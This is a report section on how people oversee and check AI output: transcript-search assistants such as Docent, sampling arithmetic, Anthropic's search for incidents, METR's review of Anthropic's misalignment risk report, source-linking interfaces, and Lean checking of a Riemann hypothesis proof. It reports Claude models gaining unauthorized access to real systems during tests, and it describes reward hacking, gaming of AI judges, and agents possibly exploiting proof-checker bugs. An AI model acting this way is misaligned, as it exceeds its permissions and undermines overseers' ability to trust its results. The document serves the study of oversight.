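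In all the reading experiments, one of the two options was known to be right, and both debaters had the whole text. If both options are wrong, or neither debater has the document that matters, a verified quotation can't reveal the problem.

### AI assistants that read transcripts

Developers also judge models by how they behave in tests, which can produce far more transcripts than people can read. Docent, a tool from the non-profit research lab Transluce, uses an AI model to search these transcripts. One collection in Docent can contain 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 300 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 20,000 hours to read it, about ten years of full-time work.

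A developer might ask Docent whether an agent is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without properly doing the task. Docent shows possible examples and asks follow-up questions until the developer has decided what counts. It then searches the collection and cites the passages that support its answer, so the developer can read only those.

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded Transluce and worked on the study by Wen and colleagues, argues that people need specialized assistants of this kind because errors become harder for them to detect as AI systems improve. He thinks general chatbots won't be enough, because they will be better than people at oversight only once AI is better than people in general, which is too late.

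Steinhardt's main argument is that many problems are hard to find but easy to confirm. A person might need weeks to discover a request that makes a coding assistant insert malware into a user's program, but checking that the request works is comparatively quick. An automated judge can therefore score each attempt to find such a request, and developers can train an oversight assistant on a very large number of scored attempts. Transluce did something similar with a small model that describes what makes individual parts of a neural network respond, and it did better than GPT-4, a much larger general model. He adds that if small specialized assistants can oversee large models, people with no stake in those models could do the oversight.

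Somebody also has to check the assistant. If an AI judge scores the assistant's explanations during training, the assistant may learn to write explanations that the judge scores highly even if they are wrong. This is the problem of the uninformed rater again, with an AI model as the rater. Transluce reduced this risk by scoring each description on how well it predicted the network's actual responses. Steinhardt accepts that the score could still be gamed to some extent, but says that manual spot checks supported the ranking.

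Steinhardt's argument is strongest for problems that the assistant reports, because a developer can open the passage and check. It is much weaker for transcripts in which the assistant reports no problem, since no single passage can show that they are clean. For summaries, Steinhardt argues that if one leaves out something important, a better summary exists that would reveal the gap, and people would prefer it if they saw both. Debate relies on the same reasoning, but the argument works only if something produces the better summary.

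He also proposes judging assistants by whether people who have used them can correctly answer detailed questions about the AI system under review. This is a better test than asking whether they found the assistant helpful. Someone still has to read at least some of the transcripts to know the correct answers.

### How many transcripts a person has to read

A random sample gives the reader evidence that the assistant did not choose. If a share p of all transcripts show a problem, the chance that a random sample of n transcripts includes at least one with the problem is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1% of transcripts show the problem, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

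A reader can miss a bad transcript even when the sample includes it, as the experiments with agent traces showed. If 1% of transcripts are bad and the reader recognizes the problem only 60% of the time, only 0.6% of transcripts would be correctly identified as bad, so the sample has to be larger.

| Share of transcripts with the problem | Sample for a 95% chance, if the reader always recognizes it | If the reader recognizes it 60% of the time |
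|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 50,000 |

The size of the whole collection hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, so a sample of 300 transcripts is as informative about a collection of one million as it is about a collection of 20,000.

It is easy to read too much into a sample that shows no problems. Suppose an assistant searches 100,000 transcripts for a problem and flags 200. A person then reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random and finds nothing wrong. The problem could still affect up to about 1% of those the assistant didn't flag, or nearly 1,000 transcripts, about five times as many as it flagged. To show with the same confidence that the assistant missed fewer than 50, the person would have to read about 6,000 and again find nothing wrong.

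A test that takes less work is to plant 100 known problems in the collection and count how many the assistant finds. But like the tests for a code change, it covers only the kinds of problem that somebody thought of.

Searching is the only practical way to find very rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found the first three cases with an AI-driven search of about 141,000 transcripts. If each of those cases occupied one transcript, a random sample would have needed about 89,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one case.

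The search still missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the fourth case was in that set. Anthropic noticed the set in August because it was gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others as serious.

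The search result is good evidence that such incidents are rare, but weaker evidence that there were only four. A search that missed half of all such cases would still find all four known ones about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The known cases had also shown Anthropic what to look for. Claude was reviewing the work of Claude models, so the check was not fully independent.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

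Most people who want to know whether an AI company's models are safe cannot read the transcripts or internal records, so they depend on what the company publishes. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It argues, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The section also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

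The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report leaves out some material from the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October. They had the internal version, so they could read examples that the public could not. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

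Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, but the effect on public readers was the same as if a summary had left out an inconvenient condition.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

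These conclusions are compatible, but if the risk is low mainly because of what the models can't yet do, the argument will weaken as models become more capable, and it will have to rely more on the methods that METR doubted. METR (2026) had already raised this doubt when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main reservation was whether the company's alignment tests were sensitive enough.

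METR's own access was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and say they worked only from the internal report. They saw more than the public did, but they were judging Anthropic's account of its evidence, with examples Anthropic had chosen. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says its changes after Anthropic's feedback were minor and left its conclusions unchanged.

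Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access", which the October reviewers did not have. On 5 November, METR published two more documents that drew on much more non-public data and dealt with a different risk, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

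METR's better access did not extend to everyone else. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider can't assume that another expert would have read it the same way.

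Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this kind of dependence in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Publishing the evidence would also let competing companies learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely discuss in private.

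In response to demands for full publication, Anthropic says that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Cotra agrees that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's November assessment partly addresses the problem with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but the table shows them where something is missing.

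## Interface designs that keep the source within reach

No interface can help outsiders check evidence that a company has redacted. But where the source is available, the interface affects how much work a check takes. Suppose the catering manager doubts the summary's claim that the auditors visited all twelve kitchens. A designer could help in at least five ways, listed here from the most work for the manager to the least:

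- A link to the whole document opens the 40-page report, and the manager has to find the right page.
- A retrieved passage shows a few paragraphs that seem relevant to the claim.
- A phrase-level link connects the words "all twelve kitchens" to the sentence in the report that gives the number as nine.
- A copied quotation or value puts the report's own words or figures into the summary.
- An AI explanation tells the manager why the claim is right.

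In designs further down the list, software does more of the checking, so it can make more mistakes. A link to the whole document is easy to produce and leaves nothing out. Its main weakness is that few people follow such links, as the search studies found, and those who do may stop before they reach the right page.

### Full articles, passages and AI explanations

In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared three of these designs. They took three news articles about threatened animals and had an AI model extract five facts from each: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatens the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The model got all 15 right, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong answers. One article reported that feeding the predators of the capercaillie, a Scottish bird,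 cut attacks on its nests from 53% to 22%. In the wrong answer, breeding success rose by 35%.

The 162 participants, members of the US public, marked each answer as correct or incorrect. On average, 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each kind of help:

- the full article as a searchable PDF
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and its topic, chosen by BM25, a standard search formula that compares words and gives rare ones more weight
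- an explanation written by an AI model

People in the last two groups couldn't open the full article.

| | Full PDF | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
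| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are calculations from the paper's averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. D is the share of wrong answers that people caught. Right answers that people accepted count toward both the share of correct judgments and the share of answers accepted, so subtracting the second share from the first leaves 0.3D − 0.3(1 − D). For the PDF group, the difference is 0.142, so D is about 0.74.

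The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different kinds of mistakes. For every 100 answers, people with AI explanations accepted about 18 wrong ones, compared with eight for the PDF group and six for the passage group. The explanation group still scored well overall because most answers were right and they accepted almost all of those. Irons and colleagues report that this group was significantly worse at spotting errors than either of the others.

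The accuracy figure would be even more misleading if errors were rarer. If 5% of answers were wrong and acceptance rates stayed the same, the explanation group would be right 95% of the time and the PDF group 90%, even though the explanation group would miss about 60% of the errors and the PDF group only 26%.

People shown passages took over a quarter less time than the PDF group and let no more errors through. But they rejected about 11 of every 100 right answers, compared with six in the PDF group. Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, because the three paragraphs may not always have contained enough to confirm the answer. Someone has to recheck a rejected answer, but that is usually better than leaving a wrong fact in a dataset.

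The kind of help made no clear difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as the location of a study. On lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the PDF than with AI explanations, and slightly more accurate than with passages, though the second difference could be due to chance. The PDF may have helped because the items in a list, such as the threats to an animal, can be spread over more than three paragraphs. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

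The explanations were poor checks by design. The prompt told the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", so it often argued for wrong answers, although it sometimes pointed out that they were wrong. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the same model had written both the answers and the explanations. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people mistake a justification for an independent check. It doesn't show that an AI told to look for errors would have the same effect. In earlier work that the paper cites, explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it.

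People who were shown explanations rated their trust in the AI that had supplied the answers at 5.4 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 in the PDF group, although people did not trust the explanations themselves more than the passages or the PDF. A persuasive explanation may therefore increase trust in the system it is supposed to help people check.

The researchers also excluded articles on which participants hadn't used the help, so the results leave out people who rarely opened it. The full PDF might do worse in everyday use, since many people would never open it. Professional data curators might also be harder to persuade than members of the public.

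### Linking each phrase to its source

A reader given a retrieved passage still has to find the relevant sentence. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tried to remove that step in *Traceable Text*. Their system shows a summary beside its source and, when the reader points at a phrase in the summary, highlights the matching words in the source. GPT-4 wrote the summary, divided it into small claims, and matched each claim to a passage.

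Because the model looks for passages after writing the summary, a link shows the passage it selected as the best match, not necessarily the one the claim came from. Medical experts checked 159 links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning and 12 wrong. One of the 18 linked "sore throat and cough" to an illness that often, but not always, causes both. A wrong link can make an unsupported claim look supported, but a link from a false claim may also lead the reader to the sentence that contradicts it.

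The researchers tested the system on 20 people, who answered questions about medical notes. Some of the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and everyone could also read the source. On those summaries, people answered correctly 70% of the time with links (28 of 40 answers) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same in both conditions, so people without links didn't know that most of their answers were wrong.

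This was the largest benefit in any experiment on source links described here, but the task favoured links. To answer each question, participants had to resolve a disagreement between the summary and the note, so they had a good idea which phrase to point at. A patient reading a summary at home has no such question and might have to try every link. The notes were also only about 300 words long. On summaries that experts had corrected in advance, the improvement was smaller (from 75% to 90%) and could be due to chance.

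### Values copied by software

Another way to prevent some errors is to stop the model from writing the facts itself. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a method that does this for structured data such as the statistics of a basketball game. Where the text needs the word "Portland", the model names the field in the data that contains the visiting team's city. Ordinary software then copies in the value, and the reader can point at it to see which field it came from.

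In 20 game reports, more than 99% of these references pointed to the right field. A simpler method, which wrote the text first and then searched the data for matching values, got 35% to 46% right. The same number can appear in many places in a table, so a match is weak evidence that the program has found the right field.

Copying ensures that a value exists in the data, but the sentence around it can still be false. The audit summary would contain the correct number of kitchens visited, but the model could still write "The auditors visited all 9 kitchens" when the caterer has twelve. A copied quotation can also mislead without its context, like the captain's promise in the debate example.

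In a test with 60 people, being able to see where each value came from cut the time needed to judge a game report by about 20%. It didn't help people find more errors, possibly because the researchers planted errors by replacing one reference with another whose value was nearly the same. For example, a player's 30 points might be replaced with another player's 28 rebounds. A reader who pointed at the 28 would find a real 28 in the data and would have to notice that it was the wrong statistic.

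HANSEL, the tool that reopens the pages a web agent relied on, also saved people time but didn't clearly help them catch more mistakes. Links therefore seem to speed up checking reliably. The evidence that they help readers find more errors is strongest when the reader already has reason to doubt a particular claim.

### Whether the summary or the source comes first

Readers can give a summary too much weight even when the source is also in front of them. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this depends on which one people see first. Its 278 US participants considered buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend.

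Everyone began with the seller's description from Amazon. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four of the reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. People rated each product on a five-point scale at every stage. The researchers created positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing the judgments in Amazon's own text, for example changing a fast autofocus to a slow one. The four reviews were either all favourable or all unfavourable, so they sometimes contradicted the summary.

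In the paper's regression model, a summary shifted opinions in its own direction by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews and 0.4 points when they saw it afterwards. Reviews had about the same effect in either position. When the two conflicted, the summary left 46% of ratings unchanged, while the reviews left 23% unchanged. People who read the summary first could therefore still change their minds if they went on to read the reviews, which many people may not do on a real shopping page.

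Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. This could partly be because people had just read a seller's favourable description, which left more room for their ratings to fall than to rise.

People were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 16% of cases, but it had moved their ratings more than the reviews had in about 28%. Users who are asked whether they rely on AI summaries will probably underestimate how much they do.

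The experiment doesn't show that the source should always come first. It had no right answers, so it measured influence and not accuracy. Four glowing reviews are also poor evidence about a product that has thousands. An accurate summary of all the reviews could be a better guide, but someone who has already made up their mind from the four may ignore it. Showing the source first makes more sense when people can read all of it, as with a short email, but then the summary saves them little time.

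### Showing the evidence before the answer

A designer can also hold back the answer until people have looked at the evidence, a kind of interruption that researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) adds one to a chatbot for food scientists. The chatbot uses a database of relationships between foods, chemicals and diseases that software extracted from more than 155,000 papers.

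The chatbot first shows a short summary of the records it has found, next to a diagram of how they connect. The answer appears only after the user ticks a box confirming that they have reviewed this evidence. The researchers chose this order after watching five people use an ordinary version of the chatbot. These users tended to read the answer first and then search for records that matched it.

Six food scientists then tried the new version. One looked for the answer in the diagram before ticking the box, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A hurried user can also tick it without reading anything, in which case the pause only produces a false record that somebody checked.

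The diagram did help one participant find two serious faults. A question about heart disease produced few results because the system searched for "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition. The database also listed curcumin as a natural part of blueberries, but the source described an experiment in which researchers injected it. A user without a background in food science might have missed both.

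The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the pause reduced overreliance. The preview is also an AI summary and may leave out important records.

*VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a more ambitious display that shows both the material a chatbot used and the material it did not. The display represents about 10,000 invented company files and messages as dots, grouped into boxes by topic, and highlights the ones the chatbot has retrieved. If someone asks for a summary of everything about marketing and nothing in the marketing box is highlighted, they can easily see that the chatbot left those items out.

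In a test with 14 people, ten noticed that the chatbot had confused different employees who shared a name. The study gives no count for the ordinary chatbot, and everyone used that version first, so practice may have helped. Participants also checked less when a question seemed simple, and they often misjudged which ones were. The display takes time to learn. An AI model wrote the topic labels, so a misleading label could hide a gap.

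### Why omissions are harder to expose

Source links start only from what the AI's output includes, so the catering manager could follow every link in the summary without reaching the renewal condition on page 31. Retrieved passages have the same limit if the software bases its search on the AI's answer, as in the CSIRO experiment. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who used retrieved excerpts worked faster than those who searched the full text but missed more key information.

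Reversing the links can help when the source is short. In the system built by Kambhamettu and colleagues, readers can hold down a key to highlight every part of the source that the summary covers, so the unmarked text is what the summary left out. This is practical for a 300-word medical note, but a one-page summary of a 40-page report would leave most of the report unmarked, and the condition on page 31 would look the same as a table of cleaning dates. VizCopilot's map has a similar limit, because it can reveal neglected topics but not individual omitted sentences. Highlighting can also encourage people to skip everything else, which is a risk with tools that point code reviewers to particular lines.

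Readers can find more by choosing what to search for themselves. A manager who knows that auditors often attach conditions could search the report for "only if", "unless" and "provided that". This takes a minute or two and doesn't depend on what the summarizer considered important. It fails if the auditors phrased the condition differently, and it wouldn't occur to a manager who had never read an audit. As Lee and colleagues point out in the VArify paper, the screen shows no sign of information that the system didn't retrieve and the user doesn't know about.

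### When the evidence is too long to read

Some evidence is too long for anyone to read in full, however good the links are. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function and how it encodes the distribution of prime numbers. As first released, the proof was 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 47,000 hours, or roughly 24 years of full-time work. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that it came with a four-page note but no paper, so mathematicians had no shorter version to check.

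The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or results already proved. If the author leaves out a necessary step, the kernel rejects the proof. This is an advantage over a summary, which can read smoothly even when it omits a crucial condition.

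The kernel can't check whether a theorem means what people think it means. Suppose a careless definition made the zeta function equal to 1 everywhere. The function would never equal zero, so any statement about all its zeros would be true, and the kernel would accept a very short, valid proof of something nobody had asked about.

People therefore still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. The statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. It covers every complex number *s* that meets three conditions:

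- ζ(*s*) = 0, where ζ is the zeta function
- *s* is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, where mathematicians already know that ζ is zero
- *s* is not 1, where ordinary mathematics leaves ζ undefined but Lean has to give it some value

The theorem is that the real part of every such *s* is ½. A mathematician can check this statement in minutes, but also needs to know that Mathlib's ζ is the usual zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes the work that added the statement to the library, along with proofs of familiar facts such as ζ(2) = π²/6, which would be false if ζ were defined as 1 everywhere. The statement also serves as an independent check, because the AI system that found the proof did not write the statement it had to prove.

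The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, for four reasons:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully checked the statement in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent proof checkers had accepted the proof.

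*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) describes many of these checks in detail. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an author who could add a false axiom could prove anything. The copy of Mathlib also matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had changed a definition. One checker took 28 minutes to go through the whole proof, and another took just over three.

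Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the same company whose model helped find the proof. The verdict comes from the proof checkers rather than from Claude's opinion of the argument, which would be a worrying basis given that connection. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download the files and rerun the checks.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike that year in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Using several checkers by different programmers reduces the danger, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two checkers, one of them written by Breitner, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept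 a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

The release proves four other statements, including a version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that these four are defined in the project's own files and not in Mathlib, so their wording needs closer checking. Still, all five statements fit in two of the 175,187 files, apart from the Mathlib definitions they use.

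The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't explain why. Mathematicians who want to understand the ideas, or use them elsewhere, still need someone to extract them from the code.

Proof checking can replace reading only when people can state exactly what they want to know and prove it from agreed assumptions. Nobody can prove from axioms that a caterer deserves a new contract. Programmers can prove some properties of software, but they have to choose the right ones. If the charity with the donor accounts asked only for a proof that its email form rejects addresses without an "@", a checker would accept the code with the permission check deleted. The list of requirements would be missing a rule about permissions, but it would be short enough for a person to read.

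### The designs compared

| Design | What it can reveal | Cost to the reader | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole document | Errors and omissions, if the reader gets that far | High, and higher for long documents | Irons and colleagues: people caught about 74% of wrong answers |
| Retrieved passages | Errors that nearby text contradicts | Moderate | Irons and colleagues: over a quarter faster than the PDF, with about 81% of wrong answers caught |
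| Phrase-level links | Errors in particular claims, and omissions from short sources | Low for each claim | Kambhamettu and colleagues: 70% correct instead of 12.5%, with questions that pointed to the error |
| Copied values or quotations | The exact figure or wording, without its context | Low | Torroba Hennigen and colleagues: about 20% faster, with no more errors found |
| AI explanation | The AI's case for its answer | Lowest | Irons and colleagues: people caught about 41% of wrong answers when the prompt asked for a justification |
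| Source before summary | What the source suggests before a summary frames it | High, unless the source is short | Wang and colleagues: the summary had less than half the influence, but accuracy wasn't tested |
| Pause before the answer | Weak or missing evidence, to an expert | An extra step that users may find confusing | Lee and colleagues (VArify): six users, with no comparison group |
| Map of used and unused files | Whole topics that the AI ignored | Time to learn the display | Lee and colleagues (VizCopilot): 10 of 14 users noticed one kind of error |
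| Proof checking | Any gap in the argument for an exact statement | Reading the statement and definitions | Lean community blog: several independent checkers accepted a proof of 17 million lines |
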